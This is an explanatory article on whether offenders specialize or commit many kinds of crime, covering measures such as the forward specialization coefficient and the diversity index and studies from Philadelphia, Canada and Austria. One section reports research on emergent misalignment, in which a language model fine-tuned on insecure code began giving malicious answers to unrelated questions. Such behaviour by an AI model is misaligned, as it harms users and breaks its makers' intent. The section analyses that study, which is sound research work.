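# Criminal versatility and the clustering of human antisocial behavior

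## What does it mean to say that bad behaviors cluster?

People who commit one kind of crime are more likely than other people to commit other kinds. Someone arrested for burglary, for example, is more likely than a person picked at random to be arrested later for assault or a drug offense. Criminologists call this tendency versatility and have studied its extent and causes for most of a century. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern among adolescents and employees who break rules at work.

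*Sexual offending runs in families* (Långström, Babchishin and colleagues, 2015) gives an idea of the size of the effect by linking Sweden's national record of convictions to its population register. Of roughly a million men aged 30 to 45 living in Sweden in 2009, 7.2% had a conviction for a non-sexual violent crime, such as assault, robbery or illegal threats. Among the 5,028 of them with a conviction for a sexual offense, 46.2% did.

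The overlap is less striking among the men convicted of non-sexual violence. Of these roughly 74,000 men, only 3% also had a conviction for a sexual offense, though that is about six times the 0.5% found among all the men. When criminologists report that offenses cluster, they mean that people who commit one offense are more likely than others to commit another, but the chance may still be small.

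### Offenders, specialists and generalists

Researchers can identify offenders only through arrests, convictions, or admissions in questionnaires, and the count varies a good deal with the measure. *Criminal Careers*, an encyclopedia entry by Land and D'Unger, estimates that between 25% and 45% of Americans ever offend, depending on the measure. It adds that most offenders commit a single offense and stop after their first arrest. A small group continues, and in a study of men born in Philadelphia in 1945, about 5 to 10% accounted for more than half of the offenses. Asking whether a person sticks to one kind of crime makes sense only for people with several offenses, so research on versatility is mostly about this minority.

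A generalist is a repeat offender who commits many kinds of crime, and a specialist is one who commits a single kind. *Patterns and Correlates of Offender Versatility and Specialization Across a 23-Year Span*, a study of at-risk young men, defines generalists by the broad range of their crimes over a lifetime. *A large-scale empirical investigation of specialization in criminal career*, by Heiler, Pham and colleagues, defines specialists as active criminals who stay within one category of offending. Whether someone counts as a specialist therefore depends on how broad the categories are. A man who has committed two robberies and an assault is a specialist if the category is "violent crime", but a generalist if "robbery" and "assault" are separate categories.

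Some crimes are so common that almost any long record will contain several of them by chance. A stricter definition of specialization accounts for this with the base rate, the share of all offenses in a population that are of a given kind. Under this definition, a person specializes if they repeat one kind of offense more than its base rate and their total number of offenses would predict.

American arrest figures show why the correction is needed. Security Magazine, reporting FBI data for 2018, gave a total of 10.3 million arrests and a rate of 27.2 robbery arrests per 100,000 inhabitants, so robbery made up just under 1% of all arrests. The FBI table *Estimated Number of Arrests* lists 1,572,579 drug arrests in 2016, and drug arrests make up about 15% of the total in a typical recent year. A man with two drug arrests may have them by chance, but two robbery arrests in a short record are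 much harder to explain that way. The number of arrests also matters, because someone with two can show at most two kinds of crime, while someone with twenty will almost certainly show variety even if he has a strong preference.

The base rate is a count of offenses, but the comparison with a person picked at random uses prevalence, the share of people who engage in a behavior, such as the Swedish 7.2%.

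Most people outside criminology seem to expect offenders to specialize in one kind of crime. Eker and Mus (2016), in *Specialization in offending*, report this belief among legislators, police and the general public. They say it leads detectives to look first for known burglars after a new burglary, and that it underlies American laws that put sex offenders on public registers, which assume that these offenders will repeat that particular kind of offense. More of the studies they review find that offenders are versatile, committing different kinds of crime, than find that they specialize. Sullivan, McGloin and colleagues, in *Rethinking the “Norm” of Offender Generality*, accept that versatility is the usual finding but suspect that it comes partly from combining offenses committed over long periods.

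Eker and Mus take an argument about versatility from the criminologist David Farrington and his coauthors. If one underlying cause produces every kind of offense, offenders should be versatile, committing all kinds, and the type of a past crime should not help predict the type of the next. If theft and violence have separate causes, thieves should keep stealing and violent people should keep hurting others.

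Statisticians express the single-root idea as a general factor. Suppose a survey asks people about theft, fighting, drug use and reckless driving, and those who do more of one tend to do more of the rest. A single score for each person can then often account for much of the correlation among the answers. The general factor is the dimension these scores measure. Some theorists believe it reflects a trait inside the person. Land and D'Unger describe the best-known example, Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi's claim that low self-control lies behind crime, problem drinking and speeding. But the factor only summarizes correlations, and a trait is one of several things that could have produced them.

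### Three claims that sound alike

"Bad behaviors cluster" can mean that the behaviors occur together, that one predicts another, or that one causes another. People easily confuse these meanings, and each requires different evidence.

The weakest claim is co-occurrence, meaning that people who show one behavior are more likely than others to show another. Statisticians call this a between-person correlation. The Swedish comparison is an example, since it counts men who had both kinds of conviction by 2009, regardless of which came first.

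The predictive claim is that learning someone has done A should raise one's estimate that the person will later do B. Behaviors can occur together at one age and still be poor guides to behavior at a later one. Land and D'Unger summarize a theory by the psychologist Terrie Moffitt that most delinquent teenagers imitate a smaller group of persistent offenders and stop as they reach adulthood. In this theory, the two groups look much the same at sixteen, but only the persistent offenders are still offending at thirty. What someone did at sixteen is therefore less predictive of their adult behavior than the tight clustering of teenage misbehavior might suggest.

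One person's crime can also predict another's when it is unlikely to have caused it. Långström and colleagues found that men whose full brother had been convicted of a sexual crime had about five times the usual odds of such a conviction themselves. For half-brothers who shared only a father, the odds were still doubled. In a related Swedish sample, just 3% of such pairs were registered in the same home, so it is hard to see how one half-brother's crime could often have caused the other's.

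Spillover is the causal claim that producing one behavior in an individual makes another more likely in that individual. Criminologists study it by asking why past offending predicts future offending. Under *state dependence*, committing a crime changes the person or their circumstances in ways that make more crime likelier. Under *population heterogeneity*, the crime has no such effect, and past and future offenses are correlated because both reflect a lasting propensity that some people have and others lack. Land and D'Unger report support for both. The cleanest test would randomly assign people to commit a burglary or not and then follow them for years, but researchers are not permitted to do this.

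### A hundred people

Bad acts can co-occur strongly without any spillover between them, as an invented example shows. Take 100 people and two bad acts, A and B. Twenty are risk-prone, and each has a 50% chance of doing A and a 50% chance of doing B. The other eighty have a 5% chance of each. For any given person the two acts are independent, so doing one doesn't change the chance of doing the other. The average numbers are as follows.

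| | People | Do A | Do B | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-prone | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Whole population | 100 | 14 | 14 | 5.2 |

So 14% of the population does B. But of the 14 people who do A, 5.2 also do B, which is 37% of them. A researcher with a questionnaire would correctly find that people who do A are more than two and a half times as likely as the average person to do B.

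The reason is that 10 of the 14 people who do A are among the twenty who are risk-prone. Learning that somebody has done A therefore raises the chance that he is risk-prone from 20% to 71%, and risk-prone people often do B. A longer record is stronger evidence. If we add a third act, C, with the same probabilities, the chance that a person does C is 14% if we know nothing about him, 37% if we know he has done A, and 48% if we know he has done both A and B. Our estimate rises as we learn more about him, but his own chance of doing C stays the same.

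If someone makes all 100 people do A, ten of the risk-prone and four of the others will still do B. Preventing everyone from doing A would also leave B at 14%. The 37% applied to people who did A of their own accord. It doesn't apply when A is imposed, because doing A is then no longer evidence that someone is risk-prone.

In a second population, all 100 people start out alike. Each has a 14% chance of doing A. Those who do A then have a 37% chance of doing B, and those who do not have a 10% chance, because here doing A weakens some restraint. As in the first population, 14 people do A, 14 do B and 5.2 do both. Counting who did what could not distinguish this population from the one with the risk-prone twenty, a point that probability theorists also make with balls drawn from urns. But if everybody in the uniform population were made to do A, 37 would do B, whereas if everybody were stopped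 from doing A, only 10 would.

Both may well occur in real populations. Land and D'Unger mention that the criminologists Raymond Paternoster and Robert Brame hold that lasting differences between people and changes within them both contribute to serious delinquency.

### From people to language models

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from an enormous quantity of examples; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to teach the model a particular job. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious or alarming answers to ordinary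 questions unrelated to code. It did so in about 20% of cases on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. They call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means conduct at odds with what a model's makers and users intend. How the bad behavior spreads from one task to others "remains unclear", according to a summary of the work by Nature Asia.

Betley and colleagues write that the result surprised even researchers in the field, and they do not compare it with human crime. The comparison is tempting, though, and seems to make the result unsurprising. Human misconduct clusters, in that people who burgle are also more likely to fight and to use drugs. By that reasoning, a model trained to do one bad thing should be expected to do others.

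This inference depends on spillover. Fine-tuning is an intervention that produced a behavior in the model, the counterpart of making somebody do A. In the population with the risk-prone twenty, making somebody do A does not change their chance of doing B, so using the 37% to predict the effect of making people do A would give a badly wrong answer. Human clustering is a direct precedent for what happened to GPT-4o only if it arises at least partly as it does in the uniform population.

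Co-occurrence and prediction would support a more modest conclusion about models that nobody has deliberately trained to misbehave. If bad behaviors cluster across models as they do across people, a tester who finds that one company's model writes insecure code unprompted has some reason to check it for other faults. This would help testers decide which models to inspect, but it would not show what narrow training does to any one model.

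The inference could still hold without A causing B if training a model to do A also changed whatever in the model corresponds to being risk-prone. This would be like moving one of the eighty into the twenty, which would raise that person's chance of doing B from 5% to 50%, along with their chance of doing A. The argument then assumes that teaching the act also shifts the disposition behind it, and no correlation between burglary and assault, however strong, can establish that.

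## How do researchers tell a specialist from a generalist?

A man's record can show two burglaries and no other crimes by chance alone, so researchers measuring specialization have to know how often this happens.

In a hypothetical population, four kinds of offense make up 50, 20, 20 and 10% of all offenses. No one specializes, so each offense is a random draw from those shares, independent of the person's earlier offenses. The chance that two offenses by the same person are the same kind is the sum of the squared shares, 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 34%. The chance that five offenses are all the same kind is the sum of the fifth powers, or about 3%.

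| Offenses on record | All of one kind, with four kinds | All of one kind, after merging the two 20% kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 42% |
| 3 | 14% | 19% |
| 5 | 3% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A third of the people with two offenses look like specialists, although the population contains none. The right-hand column shows the result if a researcher counts the two 20% kinds, say shoplifting and car theft, as a single kind, theft. More people then look like specialists, even though nobody's offenses have changed.

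Long records, by contrast, can make a specialist look like a generalist. Someone who chooses burglary 80% of the time has a strong preference for it, but he has only a one-in-three chance of committing five burglaries in a row and about a one-in-nine chance of committing ten. A researcher who counted only people with unbroken records as specialists would miss most people like him.

Looser rules also have problems. Osgood and Schreck (2007), in *A New Method for Studying the Extent, Stability, and Predictors of Individual Specialization in Violence*, discuss an earlier study that counted people as specialists if more than half of their crimes fell into one category. If half of all offenses in a population are burglaries, an offender with no preference can be expected to fall at that cutoff. Another rule calls anyone with a violent offense a violent offender, but this mostly sorts people by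 how much they offend. If 10% of offenses are violent and nobody has a preference, 19% of people with two offenses will have at least one violent offense, compared with 65% of people with ten.

Researchers can compare offending patterns with simulations of what chance would produce, which can help them tell specialization from coincidence. *Exploring criminal specialisation in co-offending groups* (2024) uses this method to study people who commit crimes together. Of the groups that offended again, 54% became specialists, for example in crimes against private property, and the simulations showed that chance did not account for the share of highly specialized groups.

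### Consecutive offenses

Early research on specialization looked at which kind of offense an offender committed next. The best-known such measure is the forward specialization coefficient, which David Farrington proposed in 1986. The researcher lists each person's offenses by date and counts, across the whole sample, how often each kind of offense follows itself and every other kind. The table below shows 1,000 invented pairs of consecutive offenses.

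| First offense | Next is violent | Next is property | Next is drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 60 | 85 | 55 | 200 |
| Property | 85 | 300 | 115 | 500 |
| Drugs | 55 | 115 | 130 | 300 |
| Total | 200 | 500 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 next offenses, 200 are violent, or 20%. If the kind of one offense had no bearing on the kind of the next, 20% of the 200 violent offenses, or 40, would have a violent offense after them. In the table 60 do. The coefficient is

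(O − E) / (R − E)

where O is the observed number of repeats, E is the number expected by chance and R is the row total. For violence this gives (60 − 40) / (200 − 40) = 0.125. A value of 0 means that people repeat the offense no more than chance predicts, and 1 means that they always repeat it. The value is negative if they repeat it less than chance predicts. Its lowest possible value is −E / (R − E), which for violence here is −0.25.

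Correcting for base rates narrows the gap between property and violent offenders but does not close it. Before the correction, property offenders look twice as specialized, because they repeat 60% of the time in the table and violent offenders only 30%. But half of the property offenders would have repeated by chance, so their coefficient is (300 − 250) / (500 − 250) = 0.20.

Farrington and his coauthors described a coefficient of 0.107 as about one-tenth of the distance from complete versatility to perfect specialization. Britt (1993), in *Modeling Specialization and Escalation in the Criminal Career*, replied that this did not show whether one-tenth was a lot. For a sense of scale, suppose that violence makes up 30% of offenses for half the offenders and 10% for the other half, that everyone offends equally often, and that nobody ever changes. The more violent half then commits three-quarters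 of the violent offenses, so the chance that the offense after a violent one is also violent is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. Chance alone would give 20%, so the coefficient is 0.05 / 0.80, or about 0.06. A coefficient that looks negligible can therefore be consistent with a threefold difference between people in their leaning toward violence.

Britt had two further objections. The coefficient measures distance from a model in which successive offenses are independent, and researchers had already found that this model rarely fits. Its sampling distribution was also unknown, so nobody could test whether it differed between, say, men and women. He proposed instead a measure from research on social mobility, which uses the same sort of table to compare the jobs of parents and children. The measure compares switching between two kinds of offense with staying with either. For violence and property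 in the table above, it is the square root of (85 × 85) / (60 × 300), or 0.63. A value below 1 means that offenders tend to stay with a kind of offense more than they switch.

Paternoster, Brame and colleagues (1998), in *The Forward Specialization Coefficient*, defended the older measure. They concluded that its sampling distribution is approximately normal and proposed tests for differences between groups, but warned that the usual formula can understate the standard error. They also found the coefficient as easy to interpret as a correlation. This is true in the simple case where violence is equally common among current and next offenses, because the coefficient for violence then equals the correlation between one offense being violent and the next being violent.

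When researchers measure specialization by how often consecutive offenses are of the same type, the result depends on the order of the offenses. Osgood and Schreck point out that the sequence robbery, robbery, burglary contains a repeat, while robbery, burglary, robbery contains none, although the two records are equally mixed. The method also needs dated offenses, which questionnaires seldom provide, and it gives one number for a whole sample rather than a score for each person. Francis, Liu and Soothill (2010), in *Criminal Specialization and switching in female offending*, add that consecutive court appearances may be two weeks or several years apart. If one appearance covers both a rape and an assault, the researcher has to pick one.

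Predicting someone's next offense from only their most recent one also discards information. Stander, Farrington and colleagues (1989), in *Markov Chain Analysis and Specialization in Criminal Careers*, studied 698 English male prisoners with at least two convictions each and found that the kinds of offense further back in a man's record also helped predict his next one.

A positive coefficient doesn't show whether people repeat the same kind of offense because of lasting differences between them or because one offense leads to another. Britt (2000), in *Correlates of Specialization and Escalation in the Criminal Career*, found some support for lasting differences in the arrest records of young men who had been in a California juvenile facility in the 1960s. He found about as much specialization as earlier studies had, but significantly less after he accounted for the men's personality, family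 and friends. The remaining specialization could reflect an effect of one offense on the next, or traits he didn't measure.

### The mix of offenses in one record

The diversity index uses a person's whole record and takes no notice of order. Ecologists use the same formula for the variety of species in a habitat:

D = 1 − Σp²

Here p is the share of the person's offenses that fall into a given category, and the sum runs over all categories. The result is the chance that two offenses picked at random from the record, with the first put back before the second pick, are of different kinds. A person with four offenses of one kind and one each of four others has shares of one-half and four times one-eighth. The squares add up to 0.25 + 0.0625, so D is 0.69. Ten offenses of a single kind give 0, nine of one kind and one of another give 0.18, and ten offenses of ten different kinds give 0.90. (Osgood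 and Schreck have this scale upside down in a footnote.)

Because the index gives every person a score, researchers can relate the scores to age, sex or marriage. It also works with self-reports. But the formula doesn't account for base rates. As Osgood and Schreck observe, the person with four offenses of one kind scores 0.69 whether those four are thefts, which are common, or sexual assaults, which are rare. The highest possible score also rises with the number of categories, from 0.67 with three to 0.90 with ten.

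The number of offenses on a person's record also affects the diversity index. Francis and Humphreys (2016) measured this effect in *Investigating the Relationship Between the Diversity Index and Frequency of Offending* by simulating 100,000 offenders at a time. They kept the probability of each kind of offense fixed and varied only the length of the record, from 2 offenses to 500. With ten equally likely categories, the average index leveled off at about 0.90 for long records, but was 0.45 for people with two offenses, 0.72 for people with five and 0.81 for people with ten. The index was therefore 50% too low at two offenses, 20% at five and 10% at ten. These percentages were nearly the same with three categories, and with the unequal shares of offense types found among real British offenders.

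This regularity arises because, if offenses are independent draws, the average index for people with N offenses is the long-run value times (1 − 1/N). In the population at the start of this section, the long-run value is 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, and the averages are 0.33 at two offenses and 0.53 at five. Multiplying a score by N / (N − 1) removes the bias, and the correction factors from Francis and Humphreys's simulations (1.995 for two offenses, 1.249 for five) match this almost exactly. The correction works for averages but not for individual scores. A two-offense record can only score 0 or 0.5, which the correction turns into 0 or 1, and neither is very informative about the person.

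This makes many comparisons doubtful. Men offend more than women, and offending rises through adolescence and then declines. Even if nobody's preferences differ, men will therefore seem more versatile than women, and people at the peak of offending will seem more versatile than older people. Francis and Humphreys mention a Dutch study in which both diversity and the number of offenses peaked at about age 25.

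The bias also complicates the work of Sullivan and colleagues, who looked at short periods because they suspected that long ones make offenders seem versatile. A short period usually contains few offenses, which automatically makes the index low. To allow for this, they divided offenders into four groups by number of crimes, but Francis and Humphreys consider that a rather crude control.

Correcting the index can change the results considerably. Francis and Humphreys started with 4,090 people who had received a conviction, caution or similar sanction in England and Wales between 2007 and 2010, and excluded the 1,292 with only one offense. Diversity rose steeply with the number of offenses before the correction, but only slightly after it. The remaining rise was statistically significant when they related diversity to the logarithm of the number of offenses, but not when they used the number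 itself. Frequent offenders seem to be a little more versatile than others, but most of the original rise came from the index's formula.

### Groups with similar records

A burglar who also handles stolen goods changes category each time he does so, which raises his diversity score and lowers the forward coefficient. Francis and colleagues would say that he specializes in a combination of two offenses, and that a burglar who also assaults people has a different specialty. They call this lifestyle specialization, and they identify the combinations with latent class analysis, which groups people with similar offense records.

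In this method, the researcher turns each person's record over a fixed period into a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each kind of offense. The researcher assumes that the people come from a certain number of hidden groups, called latent classes. Each class has a size and, for each offense, a probability that its members commit it. The researcher also assumes that offenses are independent within a class, so the probability of a whole row is the product of the separate probabilities. A computer searches for the sizes and probabilities that make the actual rows most likely. The hundred people in the previous section had this structure: the risk-prone twenty were one class and the other eighty were the second.

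Suppose the search ends with two classes of equal size. Members of both have an 80% chance of a theft conviction, but the chance of an assault conviction is 10% in the low-violence class and 60% in the other. The probability of a record with theft but no assault is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the low-violence class and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in the other. Somebody with that record therefore has a 69% chance of belonging to the low-violence class (0.72 / 1.04). If he also has an assault conviction, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.48, and that chance falls to 14%.

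Francis and colleagues studied 7,626 girls and women with convictions in England and Wales, using a version of the method that also tracks movement between classes. They used ten kinds of offense and three age bands between 10 and 25. They found five classes, one of them made up of people with no convictions in the period. The table lists the other four, with the chance of at least one conviction in the period for the offenses that stand out in each class.

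| Class | Chance of a conviction | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | Shoplifting 100% | 0.085 |
| Theft and shoplifting | Shoplifting 29%, theft 15% | 0.121 |
| Theft, receiving and fraud | Fraud 28%, theft 22%, receiving stolen goods 14%, violence 11% | 0.185 |
| Versatile | Shoplifting 67%, theft 45%, fraud 43%, drug possession 33%, receiving 33%, violence 21%, criminal damage 20%, absconding or breach of bail 13% | 0.664 |

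The class that Francis and colleagues call "versatile/frequent" has higher diversity scores than the others, but its members also offend more often, so some of that diversity will come from their longer records. The other classes' low scores should also be read with caution, because a woman with only one conviction in a period scores 0 however varied her offending.

The researcher chooses the number of classes, and the method will divide people into groups even when they differ only by degree. The search can reach different answers from different starting points, so Francis and colleagues ran it 100 times. The earlier *Patterns of Offending Behaviour* (Soothill, Francis and Fligelstone, 2002) found nine clusters among men born in 1953, one of them versatile, and less variety among women.

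The same idea can be applied to offenses instead of people. *Specialization in Criminal Careers* (2022) notes that legal categories reflect accidents in the history of the law and may be a poor guide to what offenders actually do. It identifies pairs of crimes that the same people commit more often than chance would predict, then joins these crimes into clusters, which replace legal categories in deciding who is a specialist. This avoids arbitrary groupings, but it also makes specialists easier to find, because crimes that people tend to combine now count as one kind.

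### Violence and the amount of offending

Osgood and Schreck wanted a measure that gives each person a score, corrects for base rates, and separates the kind of offending from the amount. They adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from their answers while allowing for the difficulty of each question. In their version, offenses on a questionnaire, such as "fight at school or work" or "shoplifting", replace the test questions, and rare offenses count as difficult questions.

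For each person and each offense the model is

log odds of having committed it = a + d + s × V

The odds are the chance of having committed the offense divided by the chance of not having committed it, and taking the logarithm lets the influences add up. The term a is the person's overall tendency to offend, d reflects how common the offense is, and s is the person's leaning toward violence. V is a fixed code, positive for violent offenses and negative for others. In a questionnaire with five violent and six nonviolent offenses, V is 6/11 for the violent ones and −5/11 for the rest. The codes add up to zero over the questionnaire so that s doesn't simply measure how much someone offends. The answers of a person who has committed none of the offenses, or all of them, provide no information about s.

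Researchers test for specialization by checking whether s varies between people by more than chance would produce. Osgood and Schreck ran this test on three sets of self-reports. The first came from 7,190 American high-school seniors in Monitoring the Future, a national survey. The second came from a study that followed boys from poor French-speaking families in Montreal, and the third came from an evaluation of a gang-prevention program in six American cities.

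| Sample | People | Variance of overall offending (a) | Variance of leaning toward violence (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American seniors | 7,190 | 4.26 | 4.25 |
| Montreal, age 12 | 901 | 3.14 | 1.93 |
| Montreal, age 17 | 736 | 3.57 | 2.56 |
| Six cities, grade 8 | 1,700 | 4.44 | 2.30 |
| Six cities, grade 9 | 1,501 | 4.25 | 3.00 |

In every sample, s varied far more than chance could explain. Among the seniors, its standard deviation was 2.06. For example, if a student with no leaning would have a 50% chance of having committed a fight and a 50% chance of having committed a theft, an otherwise similar student one standard deviation toward violence would have a 75% chance of the fight and a 28% chance of the theft.

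The leaning also lasted. Over five years in Montreal, the correlation between earlier and later leaning was 0.39, about the same as the 0.38 for overall offending. Over one year in the six cities, it was 0.43, against 0.64 for overall offending. These correlations are probably the best evidence in the paper that the leaning is real, because a chance pattern in a student's offenses at 12 should not predict the pattern at 17. Osgood and Schreck also compared students with extreme scores and found that those leaning toward violence reported 55 to 79% of the violent offenses but 15 to 34% of the others. This is weaker evidence, because they had used the scores to choose the groups.

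Violent and nonviolent offenses still go together. All the offenses in each questionnaire were positively correlated, so a student who had been in a gang fight was more likely than others to have stolen something, though he was even more likely to have been violent in other ways. The factors that predicted overall offending predicted the leaning toward violence more weakly and less consistently.

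A single incident can produce two positive answers on these questionnaires, for instance when someone uses a weapon in a gang fight, and this would make violent offenses look more closely linked than they are. Osgood and Schreck left out the questions that clearly overlapped, but putting them back did not raise their estimates. Individual scores for a leaning toward violence are imprecise, with a reliability of 0.39 to 0.47, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for overall offending, because most teenagers reported few offenses or none. "Violence" in these questionnaires also includes a lot of ordinary fighting. In the six cities, 44% of the eighth graders said they had hit someone, so a leaning toward violence does not imply a career in robbery.

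### Do the measures agree?

Sullivan, McGloin and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Specialization in Offending*, applied all four methods to the same data on 1,308 juvenile inmates of three California institutions in the 1960s. With each method, they found some specialization but no strong distinctions between types of offender. They considered the item-response model the most comprehensive, partly because it uses every offense in an incident and includes people with only one offense.

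That agreement comes from one group of young people in custody, and later comparisons found less agreement between measures. *Offense specialization among outlaw motorcycle gang members* (2024) reports that the members were highly versatile overall. But the measures gave inconsistent results for subgroups of members and for different categories of offense, and they seemed to measure different things. *Measurement Matters*, on 110 violent and sexual offenders in western Canada, likewise found that evidence of specialization depended on the measure.

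The measures may all show that a sample is mostly versatile but differ on which members or offenses are the most specialized. A claim that one group specializes more than another is hard to judge without knowing which measure the researcher used, how many offenses each person had, and how the researcher grouped those offenses.

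## Do most repeat offenders commit many kinds of crime?

Most do, according to police records from Canada and Austria. But in the same records, people with several offenses repeat the same kind of crime more often than chance would predict, which is evidence of specialization. The amount of versatility and specialization a researcher finds depends largely on the length of the records and the number of crime categories.

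Everyday language reflects the popular belief that offenders specialize. Kyvsgaard (2002) observes in *Specialization or Versatility in the Types of Offenses*, a chapter of her study of 45,000 Danish offenders, that calling someone "the burglar" or "the sex offender" implies that he has committed that kind of crime before and will do so again.

### Following children into adulthood

Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin published an early test of this idea in 1972. They collected police records on all 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from their tenth to their eighteenth birthdays. About 35% had at least one recorded offense, and 54% of those had more than one. The researchers sorted the offenses into injury, theft, damage, combinations of these, and lesser offenses that involved none of them.

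A boy's chance of committing each type of offense hardly changed from his first offense to his fifteenth, so boys did not become more specialized as their records grew. The type of one offense did help a little in predicting the type of the next. Erickson's (1973) review of their book, *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort*, quotes their description of this as "a weak propensity toward offense type specialization."

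Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1985), in *Delinquency in Two Birth Cohorts*, repeated the study with 13,160 boys born in 1958 and found a stronger tendency to repeat the same type of offense. These boys repeated every type more than chance would predict, while the boys born in 1945 had done so only for theft and combined offenses, not damage. In both groups, though, a boy's most likely next offense was a lesser one, whatever he had just done.

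Statistics Canada's *Specialization and versatility in offending* covers 18,753 young people, born in 1987 or 1990, whom police had linked to at least two incidents. It leaves out offenses against the administration of justice, such as breach of probation, and sorts the rest into three broad categories: offenses against people, offenses against property, and everything else. Young people count as specialized if all their offenses fall into one category. This was true of 35% of those born in 1987 and 43% of those born in 1990. Most of these specialists committed property offenses. Only 7% of the repeat offenders born in 1987 and 10% of those born in 1990 had records consisting entirely of offenses against people.

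Among Canadians born in 1987, 50% of people with two incidents were specialists, compared with 20% of people with five. Over 90% of those with twelve or more were versatile. These figures count people as specialists only if all their incidents were the same kind of crime, which becomes rare as records grow, even among people with a strong preference. Tracy and his coauthors instead measured how often boys in Philadelphia repeated their last kind of offense. They found that repetition was more pronounced among boys with at least nine offenses than among those with at least five, which need not conflict with the Canadian results.

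Police records leave out undetected crimes, so a young man with two recorded thefts may have committed many other offenses. Two studies therefore added the offenders' own reports. In *Patterns and Correlates of Offender Versatility and Specialization Across a 23-Year Span*, Margit Wiesner, Karen Yoerger and Deborah Capaldi followed 206 at-risk men from late childhood to age 31 or 32. Versatility predominated whether they analyzed the group as a whole or each man separately. Mulvey, Piquero and Schubert (2014) studied 1,354 serious adolescent offenders over seven years and also found that specialization was the exception.

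### Every charge in one country

Heiler and colleagues used a much larger set of records, all the charges that Austrian police brought between January 2015 and November 2021. These involved about 581,000 people and 233 offenses in the criminal code. The researchers grouped together offenses that the same people tend to commit.

The researchers first counted how many people had been charged with both offenses in each pair, then compared that number with the number expected by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a fraud charge and 50 have a forgery charge. If the two were unrelated, about five people would have both. If 15 do, the probability of getting so many by chance is below one in 10,000, and the researchers would link fraud with forgery. Because some pairs would pass this test by luck, they divided the threshold for significance by the number of pairs they tested.

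They then grouped the crimes with an algorithm called Infomap, which simulates a walker moving at random along the links between crimes and puts crimes in the same cluster if the walker tends to linger among them. This produced 21 clusters, one of which included fraud, embezzlement and forgery, and another rape and sexual harassment.

A specialist in this study is someone whose charges all belong to one cluster. Of the roughly 64,000 people with at least five charges, 17% were specialists and 83% were generalists. But 17% is far more than chance would produce. If charges were random draws from the 21 clusters, only about 0.2% of people with five charges would have them all in one cluster.

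The excess is partly due to the method, because grouping crimes in this way makes specialists easier to find. The data also don't show whether several charges came from one event, and a single fraud could produce five charges. A single event can also make an offender look more versatile, because one that involves both theft and bodily injury produces charges in two clusters.

Heiler and colleagues also measured repetition within each cluster, using the 131,000 people with more than one charge. They ordered each person's charges by date and calculated how often a charge in a cluster came directly after another from the same cluster. They divided this by the cluster's overall share of charges and took the base-2 logarithm. A score of 0 means that people repeat crimes from that cluster as often as chance predicts, 1 means twice as often, and 4 means sixteen times as often. They classed clusters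 that scored above 4 as specialist and those below 4 as generalist.

The table gives the scores for all but three very rare clusters. The last column shows roughly what each score would be if people always repeated the crime, based on the cluster's share of all charges.

| Cluster | Share of charges | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street crime (theft, vehicle taking) | 26.6% | 1.31 | 1.9 |
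| Crimes against freedom (threats, coercion, battery) | 22.3% | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| Economic crime | 16.0% | 2.42 | 2.6 |
| Drug crime | 16.0% | 1.73 | 2.6 |
| Property crime (damage, trespassing, arson) | 8.6% | 2.29 | 3.5 |
| Violent crime | 4.9% | 2.50 | 4.3 |
| Sexual crime | 2.5% | 4.27 | 5.3 |
| Crimes against justice (perjury, defamation) | 1.7% | 4.49 | 5.9 |
| Animal cruelty | 0.31% | 7.13 | 8.3 |
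| Counterfeiting | 0.27% | 7.91 | 8.5 |
| Corruption | 0.24% | 8.32 | 8.7 |
| Childcare crimes (neglect, abduction) | 0.18% | 6.57 | 9.1 |
| Computer crime | 0.15% | 7.60 | 9.4 |
| Election fraud | 0.09% | 8.39 | 10.1 |
| Participation in suicide | 0.08% | 5.66 | 10.3 |
| Prostitution crimes (pimping, trafficking) | 0.06% | 9.30 | 10.7 |
| Environmental crime | 0.03% | 11.59 | 11.8 |
| Terrorism | 0.02% | 8.47 | 12.1 |

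The threshold of 4 mostly separates common crimes from rare ones. A crime that makes up more than one-sixteenth of all charges can't reach 4 even if the people who commit it never commit anything else, and five of the six clusters that the researchers assigned to generalists are above that share. Street crime has one of the lowest scores, but judging from the figures, roughly two-thirds of street crimes are followed by another street crime, compared with about 4% for participation in suicide, which counts as a specialist's crime.

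Violent crime is the exception, because its score could have passed the threshold but fell well short. Heiler and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that people rarely specialize in violence. Still, a score of 2.50 means people repeat violent crimes almost six times as often as chance predicts.

Tumminello, Edling and colleagues (2013), in *The Phenomenology of Specialization of Criminal Suspects*, developed the clustering method that Heiler and colleagues adapted. They studied 336,069 people whom Stockholm-area police suspected of crimes between 1991 and 2007, and compared the real records with two simulated populations. To simulate pure generalists, they shuffled the crimes among the suspects at random while preserving how many kinds each suspect had committed and how common each kind was. The simulated pure specialists each stayed within one chapter of the penal code.

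For each population, they then measured how much of the correlation among 376 kinds of crime a single shared dimension accounted for. It was 16.7 for the generalists, 5.5 for the specialists and 11.3 for the real suspects, about halfway between. The shared dimension was strongest among the simulated generalists, even though their crimes were assigned at random. This happened because some suspects had committed many more kinds of crime than others, which is enough to make nearly all crimes correlate.

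### The effect of a long record

Statistics Canada concludes that the number of offenses largely explains who is specialized and who is versatile, since each new incident is another chance to add a different kind of crime. Heiler and colleagues, by contrast, found that specialists and generalists had almost the same average number of charges (11.26 and 11.22).

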